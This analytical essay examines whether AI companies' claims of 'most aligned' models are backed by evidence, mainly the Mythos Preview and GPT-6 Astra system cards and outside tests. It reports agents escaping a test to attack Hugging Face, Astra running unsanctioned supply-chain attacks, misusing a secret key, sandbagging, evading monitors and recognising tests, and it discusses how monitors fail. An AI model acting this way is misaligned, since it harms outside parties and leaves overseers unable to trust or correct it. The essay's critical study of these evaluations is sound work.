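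The comparison with a guide is weaker on this point. Clients can judge an experienced guide by years of climbs, and the guide shares the danger and wants to get down alive. Anthropic had known Mythos Preview for only a few weeks and had to infer its carefulness from tests and early use.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. A thousand deleted files and one permanent security hole might have the same expected harm, but perhaps only the files can be recovered. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

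### How much a clean result is worth

The measured rate can be badly wrong if a misaligned model behaves well during tests. How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tests are to catch such a model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of misalignment before testing, *d* is the share of misaligned models that the tests catch, and *f* is the share of aligned models that they wrongly flag.

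In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 5%, or 500, are misaligned in some dangerous way. The tests wrongly flag 10% of the 9,500 aligned models, so 8,550 of those pass. If the tests catch 60% of the misaligned models, 200 of them also pass. A model with a clean result then has a 200 in 8,750 chance of being misaligned, or about 2.3%. If the tests catch 95%, only 25 misaligned models pass, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. If the tests catch only 10%, the same share as they flag among aligned models, the chance after a clean result is still 5%, the same as before testing.

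The same clean result can thus leave eight times as much risk if the tests catch 60% of misaligned models rather than 95%. Anthropic has some evidence about the real detection rate, because its researchers have deliberately made misaligned models and checked whether auditors could find the fault. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone found 7 of 10 planted quirks. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, and cleared both harmless ones.

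In the most recent exercise, the audit did not detect that researchers had trained a model to introduce bugs into code. The model did this only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors never created those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behavior.

These results don't give one reliable catch rate. The models in the earlier exercises were all weaker than Mythos Preview, and only one exercise used a fault that researchers had worked extensively to make hard to find. A capable model with its own reasons for hiding something might be much harder to catch.

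Tests could catch even fewer problems if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal computations and estimated that the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main audit, often without writing this down. Outside testers asked an early version to distinguish real use from simulated use, and it was right 78% of the time. The testers therefore advised caution about their own finding that it never sabotaged research unprompted. Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, while its deception and power-seeking changed little.

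An audit can also miss a fault because it is rare. If a fault never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770, at the usual 95% confidence level. Audit sessions are more provocative than ordinary use, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how hard it is for an audit to rule out behaviour that occurs a few times in a million.

Anthropic's best answer to these doubts is the model's record in real work rather than in tests, which employees and automated monitors observed for weeks. The company also argued that Mythos Preview was too poor at keeping secrets to hide a consistent misaligned goal in so many different settings. In one test, when it reasoned at length, it completed a hidden side task without a monitor noticing about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. It also could not reliably keep a password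 secret over a long conversation.

The model's written reasoning may have become less trustworthy. Because of a technical error, the software that awarded rewards had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. That may have taught the model to write reasoning that earned rewards, which would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring it. Anthropic disclosed the error and said it did not know how much difference the error had made.

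A misaligned model would also have to get past Anthropic's monitoring. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors. About three-quarters of the tester's ordinary strategies fail against the current monitors, but the best strategy almost always succeeds. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find this strategy on its own, and acknowledged that its defences relied significantly on obscurity.

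Anthropic started from a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with consistent misaligned goals. After testing, it concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. This reasoning has the same form as the calculation above, without the numbers. The conclusion seems reasonable, but much of the reassurance comes from what the model could not yet do. Anthropic wrote that its standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

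### What became of the second half

Anthropic stated the qualification alongside the claim of better alignment. The system card's one-page abstract contains neither claim, but the introduction calls the model the best-aligned by essentially all available measures and immediately warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning. Both claims appear in full on page 54, at the start of the alignment chapter. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter essay, criticizes Anthropic for documenting problems with its safety tests past page 200 of a system card. In the Mythos Preview card, the failure of the 24-hour review and the 29% figure both appear by page 62.

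Commentary often reported both that the model was better aligned and that it was more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* opened with both claims and concluded that alignment does not necessarily create safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called the statement combining them one of the most important sentences in the card. A forum reader's *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* described the model as the most aligned to date "but also most dangerous for capability reasons". Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), by contrast, led with the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic had arranged for the model.

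Transformer's headline said that Mythos "tries to hide it" when it breaks the rules, in the present tense, although Anthropic had reported clear cover-ups only in early versions. Leaving out that qualification made the model look less safe, whereas critics of safetywashing expect simplified messages to make models look safer.

There is a strong case for calling the card a model of candour. Anthropic published incidents that outsiders would probably never have discovered, explained why its tests had missed them, and put the unwelcome claim next to the flattering one. It also corrected the original *Alignment Risk Update*, dated 7 April, which said that Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, Anthropic narrowed this to an achievable path to significant improvement on at least the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview, and recorded the change at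 the front of the report.

On the less favourable reading, readers will remember the headline claim and forget its qualification. "Best-aligned" is short and makes sense on its own, while the qualification sounds like a contradiction until someone explains the mountain guide analogy. There is some support for this in the later card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic's summary refers to "our best-aligned model, Mythos Preview" without mentioning risk in that sentence. The omission is small, since the sentence compares scores on alignment measures, but it shows how the phrase can become a title. A plainer claim, such as "lowest measured rate of misbehaviour", would need less explanation and be harder to mistake for a claim about total risk.

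The wording for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was closer to this. Anthropic wrote that "in tests of its behavior" the model was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It added that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The phrase "in tests of its behavior" limits the ranking to what Anthropic had tested. The company later placed the same limit on "safer than its predecessor" in its November post on evaluations.

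Mythos 5 soon showed why that limit matters. Anthropic later examined cases in which Claude models took offensive actions on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that this was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic called the actions misaligned, but narrow in scope because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

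## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: the claim to be the most aligned model

Anthropic had ranked Mythos Preview only against its own earlier models. OpenAI made a much broader comparison when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI made narrower claims further down the launch page and in its more technical documents. The launch page later calls Astra "our most aligned model", which compares it only with OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", the company's previous leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same comparison and describes the test results as "some evidence" that Astra's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

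Customers and the press got the broad version of the claim. Engadget ran the headline *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A week after the launch, OpenAI repeated the claim to business customers in a second post, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*. In Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, Sam Altman calls Astra the company's "most aligned model ever".

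### The Hugging Face incident

These claims came less than two months after a serious failure. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. It judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

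No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They went far outside the limits of a hard task, which raised the question of whether OpenAI's next model, Astra, would stay within its limits. The question mattered more because Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests.

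### The evidence for the claim

OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on a new set of alignment evaluations. These are the main results in the card, and lower is better throughout.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a decoy outside the task, during extremely hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
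| Trying to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working round a warning or barrier in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful side effects in computer tasks, without confirmation rules | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with the confirmation rules that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Higher-severity flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol on every row of the table, often by a wide margin. The launch page featured the decoy test, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident. The page gives Sol's rate on that test as 48% rather than the table's 55.4%, but both give Astra's rate as zero.

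Press reports gave two different results for the computer-use test, both published by OpenAI. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4% in the card and from 22.0% to 2.4% on the launch page. For the launch page, OpenAI used a simpler set-up so that it could also test other companies' models, and explained in a footnote that this can change the error rates. Neither pair describes what customers experience, because by default the model has instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. With those instructions, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a less than threefold improvement, compared with more than ninefold on the launch page.

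The simpler set-up also provides the evidence for calling Astra "the world's" most aligned model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 18.3%. Of the six rows of alignment results in the launch page's table, only this one includes scores for another company's models. OpenAI designed the test itself, compared Astra with three models from a single competitor, and noted that the companies' safeguards and tools still differed. The results support a claim about one kind of computer task, but they are weak evidence for a ranking of every model in the world.

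Even the comparison with Sol can overstate Astra's improvement, because developers often build tests from situations in which their older models failed. Suppose two equally good models each fail on an independent random 10% of prompts. If the developer tests both only on the prompts the first model failed, the first will fail every time and the second about 10% of the time, so the second will look ten times better.

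In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Sol refused 5.8% of the time on one set of prompts about biological risks, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI wrote that it expected its earlier models to score low because attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models. Astra also did better against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation and had played no part in its training, so the improvement is probably real. But the size of the improvement on the fixed prompts depends heavily on how OpenAI chose those prompts.

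### Half as many flags

The coding simulation avoids much of this problem because it used 54,218 ordinary tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step and had Sol and Astra each redo that step, while another AI model simulated the software tools they called. A monitor then rated the severity of their behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

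Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. If the models were equally prone to this behaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The reported fall is 53%, but with so few flags, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69%.

Astra received one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks. In one case, it found a secret key while investigating a fault and used the key without permission to read internal messages. Against the general trend, it also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. By the formula in the previous section, halving the rate of bad actions leaves the expected harm unchanged if people give the model twice as much work, and OpenAI was advertising Astra as a model people could delegate more to.

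OpenAI described the simulation as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside customers use the model differently. To check how realistic the simulation was, it asked Sol to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. Sol mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, a good result given that a perfect simulation would have scored about 50%.

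### A model that is harder to monitor

The flags have another weakness, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less informative than Sol's. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

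The number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

$$\frac{34}{73} = \frac{m_A \times d_A}{m_S \times d_S}$$

Here *m* is the true number of serious incidents for Astra (*A*) or Sol (*S*), and *d* is the share of them that the monitor catches. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's catch rate for Astra would have to be only 47% of its rate for Sol. For instance, it might catch 90% of Sol's incidents and 42% of Astra's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, because they are visible in the model's actions. OpenAI found that monitors given only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Such a gap is more plausible for subtle faults, such as deliberately poor work. The fall in flags therefore probably reflects better behaviour, but part of it may be due to the monitor catching a smaller share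 of incidents.

In public, OpenAI stressed that the findings about monitoring came "largely" from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The launch page mentioned only tests with explicit instructions to do this, which left out some of the card's results. Monitorability also fell in a set of standard tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out what the monitor needed. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew one was present, which OpenAI had not seen in Sol.

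The adversarial results were worse. When researchers told Astra to secretly underperform on a test, it could do so without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in simulated sabotage. Astra also had much more control over what it wrote while reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Researchers gave the models odd instructions for how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The skill is useless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it look innocent.

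OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, so it should still leave traces when a task requires such reasoning. In the sabotage tests, a specialized monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions missed almost nothing. The news site Transformer called Astra "functionally illegible", which goes beyond what these tests found.

But Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that monitorability had no good substitute. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, also at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. The tests could not easily confirm or rule out this suspicion. Transformer also reported that OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

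### Signs that the model knew

A test is also less informative if the model recognizes it as a test. In the coding simulation, 9.6% of Astra's sessions contained signs of evaluation awareness, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it can only exclude tasks where a model wrote down its awareness, and Astra writes down less.

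Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for Sol. Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence "about the model's alignment or misalignment", because its testing time was short and Astra's output so often mentioned being in a test. Such remarks appeared in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

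Apollo's conclusion means only that these tests, like an audit that rarely catches a misaligned model, should barely change anyone's opinion about Astra's alignment either way. Readers could easily mistake it for a finding that Astra is misaligned.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a test resembling the summer's incidents to see whether Astra would attack outsiders to get an answer. It gave Astra a very difficult hacking exercise in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI's blocking safeguards were off, and nothing in the test was connected to a real network.

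In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. But in a subset of the runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra mentioned the task's limits in its reasoning every time and often exceeded them anyway.

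OpenAI published those figures in its card on launch day, without a figure for Sol. AISI supplied the comparison on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% is more than double the rate in the card, so the two should not be read as the same measurement. AISI concluded that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

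Astra did worse than Sol on this test, which contradicts even the modest version of OpenAI's claim, at least for one kind of behaviour. Astra's greater skill may explain some of the gap, because a weaker model could try the same attack and fail to finish it. But AISI also counted unfinished activities, such as creating false identities, and reported that Astra did these more often too.

The details are less one-sided than the totals. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is better than not asking, but not if the model treats an automated reply as permission.

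AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and it was sometimes right about the details that gave it away. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the test is weak evidence of how it would act in reality. AISI responded in the card by citing earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting. AISI also ran its older test of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research unprompted, and found no cases.

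Anyone who discounts Astra's attacks in AISI's test because the model suspected it was in a simulation should also discount its perfect score on OpenAI's decoy test, because there it often reasoned that the task might be deliberately impossible.

### Particular faults or their cause

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not encouraged by the zeros in OpenAI's results. According to Transformer, he thought the sudden fall from a high rate to almost nothing on several specific behaviours looked like "whack-a-mole". He suspected that OpenAI had covered up particular problems without changing the underlying drives. For example, a model might still prioritise finishing a task over staying within its limits, and have learned only to avoid the kinds of shortcut that bring a penalty.

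If Greenblatt is right, Astra should improve most where OpenAI already knew about a fault, less in ordinary work, and perhaps not at all in new situations. The results fit this fairly well. Astra's failures fell to zero on the decoy and message-board tests, which both grew out of the Hugging Face incident. In everyday coding, serious flags fell by half. But Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's test, even though it closely resembled the decoy test in giving the model a nearly hopeless hacking exercise and a tempting way to cheat.

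OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. It wrote in the card that it had not built training exercises to imitate the decoy test or the incident. It had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and it used the decoy test to check whether the effect carried over. It built two of the other tests, on warnings and on the automated reviewer, only after Astra's training had ended. Failures on the warnings test fell from 64% to 19%, which is hard to explain as the result of training for that test. One would expect a partial improvement in a situation nobody trained for if the training had a general but incomplete effect.

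The two accounts are partly compatible. Penalizing many kinds of cheating may produce a real habit of respecting limits, which may still fail when the task is hard enough and the limit is vague. The disagreement is over how far to rely on that habit in a more capable model. AISI's results give some reason for caution, because Astra behaved far better when the limits were explicit, and users can't write down every limit in advance.

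OpenAI's broader defence was that alignment is its "primary lever" against harmful behaviour and monitoring is a second layer. On this view, a fall in monitorability is tolerable if the model behaves harmfully less often. Ranking alignment above monitoring is sensible, since a well-behaved model with poor monitoring is safer than a badly behaved one with good monitoring. The company also extended its monitoring to nearly all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, which takes considerable computing power.

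The argument is weaker as a reason to release Astra. The less a company can rely on monitoring, the better its evidence of alignment has to be, and Astra's written reasoning was part of that evidence. The argument isn't entirely circular, because the computer-use and decoy tests measured what the model did, but evaluation awareness matters most in those tests. OpenAI acknowledged that if monitorability kept falling this way, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch that the company would not scale further if monitoring fell below a certain level. He did not say what the level was, and Transformer asked why Astra had not already reached it.

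OpenAI deserves credit for publishing nearly all the evidence that critics used. It listed the decline in monitorability among the seven main points of the safety overview and mentioned it in a paragraph on the launch page. Six days after the launch, it revised the card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also invited AISI and Apollo to test the model and published their doubts, which a company trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

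The slogan is conveniently ambiguous. A customer who reads "the world's most aligned model" will probably think people can trust Astra to stay under control. OpenAI had evidence only that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests. That narrower claim would have fitted on the launch page and would have remained mostly true after AISI published its comparison on 28 September.

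### After the launch

On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the next model in the series. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gave a slightly different reason: the existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

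Staying within scope was what OpenAI had praised in Astra 25 days earlier. The decision supports OpenAI's account of itself in one respect, because the company let an alignment test stop a profitable release, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o. It also shows that good results for one model may not carry over even to the next version, although the two presumably shared much of their training.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned. Outsiders had learned most of what they knew about Astra's faults from such reports, though his departure is not evidence against the figures in the Astra card. By then, OpenAI was also among the companies facing a federal inquiry.

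The pause in releases was short, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the general public, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no 2026 model to break into. The new model, tested without the public version's safeguards, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol had never succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished.

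## Ten years of company documents: which words were used and for what

Each of the cases so far relies on a few announcements, which a critic can pick to suit the argument. Two studies published in 2026 covered many more documents. One counts words in ten years of OpenAI's web articles and papers, and the other is a close reading of 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Counting words at OpenAI

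In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined how often OpenAI used the vocabulary of ethics compared with related words. They collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 on the news and research pages of OpenAI's website. They grouped variants of a word by hand, so that "safe" and "safety" counted as one concept, and counted each concept's mentions by year. They also read the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag.

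| Word or phrase | Mentions in OpenAI's web articles |
|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 687 in 2024, the peak |
| Risk | 386 in 2024 |
| Alignment | Very few before 2019, rising to 57 by 2022 |
| Responsible | About 50 a year from 2023 |
| Benefiting humanity | Never more than 18 a year |
| Ethics, ethical | 7 in 2024, the peak |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The word appeared most often in the announcement of a new chief compliance officer, whose job title at Uber had included it.

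The researchers did not adjust the counts for the number or length of the articles, so the growth in "safety" doesn't by itself show greater emphasis on it. A company that mentions safety five times in every post would go from 100 mentions a year to 600 by publishing 120 posts instead of 20. Comparing words within a single year avoids this problem. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's articles mentioned safety 98 times as often as ethics. The table's figures for alignment and safety come from different years, so they don't show how much more often OpenAI wrote about one than the other.

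Word counts also combine different senses of a word. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, mostly in the reinforcement learning sense of a rule by which a program chooses its next action. When the word became common again in 2023, it more often meant rules and governance. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this because they also looked at neighbouring words. The use of "safety" changed in a similar way. In 2019, some mentions referred to Safety Gym, a set of OpenAI test environments, and by 2024 some referred to the company's Safety and Security Committee. The yearly totals combine all these uses, so they can't show whether OpenAI was writing more about the control problem or more about harmless content.

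The researchers also checked 180 publications by OpenAI staff, some written with outsiders, and found the word "ethics" in 31 of them, or 17.2%. They examined 30 of these closely. This sample includes only publications that contain the word, so it can show how OpenAI's researchers used it but not how often. In most of the 30, the word appears three times or fewer, often in passing.

Wilfley and colleagues took the difference between 17.2% and 3.8% as a sign that OpenAI talks about ethics mainly to academic readers. But papers are usually longer than web articles, and a longer text has more chances to include any given word. Suppose that every stretch of text as long as a typical web article has a 3.8% chance of mentioning ethics. The chance for a paper five times as long is then:

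$$1-(1-0.038)^5 \approx 17.6\%$$

Length alone could therefore explain the whole difference. The three papers that mentioned ethics most, 9 to 12 times each, better support the researchers' view. OpenAI wrote two of them with outside partners, and all three date from 2018 to 2020.

OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. A 2023 post about preparing for very capable AI, "Planning for AGI and beyond", first had the tag "Safety & Alignment" and later only "Safety". Wilfley and colleagues read such changes as signals of how OpenAI wants people to see its work. That may be right, but companies also merge tags when they tidy up a website, and one post is weak evidence.

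The researchers conclude that there is significant ethics-washing, which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting it constrain what the company does. The word counts are odd evidence for this, because a company that hardly mentions ethics is not using the word to improve its image. The 45 articles under "Ethics & Safety" that never mention ethics are better evidence. But showing ethics-washing requires comparing a company's words with its conduct, and the researchers examined only words, leaving the comparison with OpenAI's technical practices to future research.

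### Reading 75 documents closely

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the language of a text gives some people authority and leaves others out. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took 25 Google search results for each company, excluding marketing and anything by outside authors. Two of them developed a set of labels by coding small batches of documents separately and comparing the results. One then applied the labels to all 75 documents.

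De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely. Anthropic invited researchers and policy experts to help because it could not do the work alone. Google wanted guidance from governments, and warned that users might trust a system more than its accuracy justified. The documents were much less clear about accountability, defined in the study as the obligation to explain and justify actual harms. They described at length who should help prevent harm, but not who would face consequences when it happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

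The companies also described safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and improves them as people use them. De and colleagues argue that such language leaves room for failure. If nobody can ever finish making a system safe, no single failure proves that the company did too little.

The same sentence can also be read innocently. OpenAI can't foresee every use of a product, and the flattering GPT-4o update showed how much a company's own tests can miss. Anthropic compared its evaluations to aviation, which suggests a way to choose between the two readings. Safety work on an aircraft continues for as long as it flies, but the aircraft also has to meet a fixed standard before it carries passengers. The fact that safety work never ends is therefore a poor excuse for having no standard at release. A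 fair critic would ask whether a company has such a standard and whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

The sample has several weaknesses. The top 25 search results may not be typical of what a company publishes. "Responsibility" and "accountability" were among the search terms, so the documents were likely to discuss them, though this can't explain why the companies were vaguer about accountability. More than a dozen of the passages about Google come from one document. Only nine of the 75 texts were help or research documents, so the study shows little about how companies write in system cards, where they have admitted many of their models' faults.

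Close reading also depends on the reader. De and colleagues call their readings "situated", meaning that they reflect the readers' own position, and say that others can't generalize from them. They began with a broad view of safety that included equity and accountability, so they were likely to notice where these were missing. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might have complained that the same pages contained too little about how to prevent it.

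Both studies used only public texts, so they cannot establish what the companies intended, which would take internal documents or interviews. They also cannot show how the language affected readers. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI's change of vocabulary "significantly impacted perceptions" of who and what matters in AI, but they did not measure anyone's perceptions. De and colleagues are more careful on this point, and suggest surveys and controlled experiments to find out how people respond.

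### Three different charges

Critics of companies' safety language make at least three complaints that often seem like one, and the remedies can conflict. For example, a company that moved money from research on controlling future systems to work on biased decisions would partly satisfy many ethics scholars but confirm the worst suspicions of many alignment researchers.

**Ethics scholars complain that "safety" displaces justice and accountability.** A company's vocabulary helps determine which problems count and who gets to work on them. If unfair treatment is called a safety defect, engineers can measure it and announce an improvement, whereas calling it an injustice lets the people it harmed ask who decided to use the system on them and what they are owed. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff, while talk of alignment shuts out social scientists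 and affected communities. De and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Lazar and Nelson that criticized the focus on long-term risks and called for more accountability, inclusion and equity.

However, "safety" can include these concerns, as it does in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. There is also little evidence that "safety" displaced "ethics". On OpenAI's website, mentions of ethics peaked in the same year as mentions of safety, and were rare even then, so they could not have declined much. Neither point answers the complaint about accountability, because a company can use any word for a harm and still not say who will be held responsible for it.

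When alignment researchers complain of "safetywashing", they usually mean that easy safety work displaces the control problem. A single broad word makes the displacement harder to notice. Wilfley and colleagues unintentionally provide some support for this. They used software to group related phrases by meaning, and found that in web articles for a general audience, topics such as engineering, security, governance and public engagement merged, with safety at the centre. In OpenAI's research papers, the topics stayed more distinct.

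De and colleagues quote OpenAI's answer, which is that safety is something to invest in "across multiple time horizons", from aligning today's models to aligning far more capable future systems. On this view, the work is continuous and one word for it is appropriate. In the documents De and colleagues sampled, Google also described systems that might deliberately get round their safeguards, and Anthropic discussed systems acting against their designers' intentions. These are good reasons to doubt that the companies want people to forget about loss of control. But a company can say it invests in every time horizon without disclosing how much it spends on each. That matters because OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power for Superalignment.

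**The third complaint is that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies' commercial interest.** In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe argues that American AI companies have little to protect them from cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals are Chinese and release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. According to a Mozilla report from September, the best of these models were about four months behind the leading closed American ones. If governments conclude that powerful AI is too dangerous for most companies to build or share, the companies already ahead will benefit. Von Thun warns against letting them form a "safety cartel".

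Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of recent calls to slow down "very suspicious", but attributes the calls to a mixture of real concern and commercial anxiety. Von Thun, also a critic of the companies, believes that many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held".

A company can have a selfish reason to give a true warning. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that when other people remove the trained refusals from open-weight models, the harm the modified models could do outweighs their value to researchers. Recent competition cannot explain where the warnings came from, since OpenAI already said in 2023 that it could not control a superintelligence. Competition could still explain why companies now repeat the warnings more loudly, or which rules they ask for.

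One test of a company's sincerity is whether it acts on its own warnings when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although a product too dangerous to sell freely also sounds impressive. Rules the companies did not write would be a stronger test. Von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires evaluations and incident reports for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, whoever makes them.

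### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

In early 2026, a change to OpenAI's mission statement became evidence for the view that the company now puts profit before safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reported in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the statement in its tax filing. The non-profit that controls OpenAI must describe its mission in a public tax return every year, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether the non-profit still deserves its tax exemption.

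OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings between 2023 and 2024. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gives it only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

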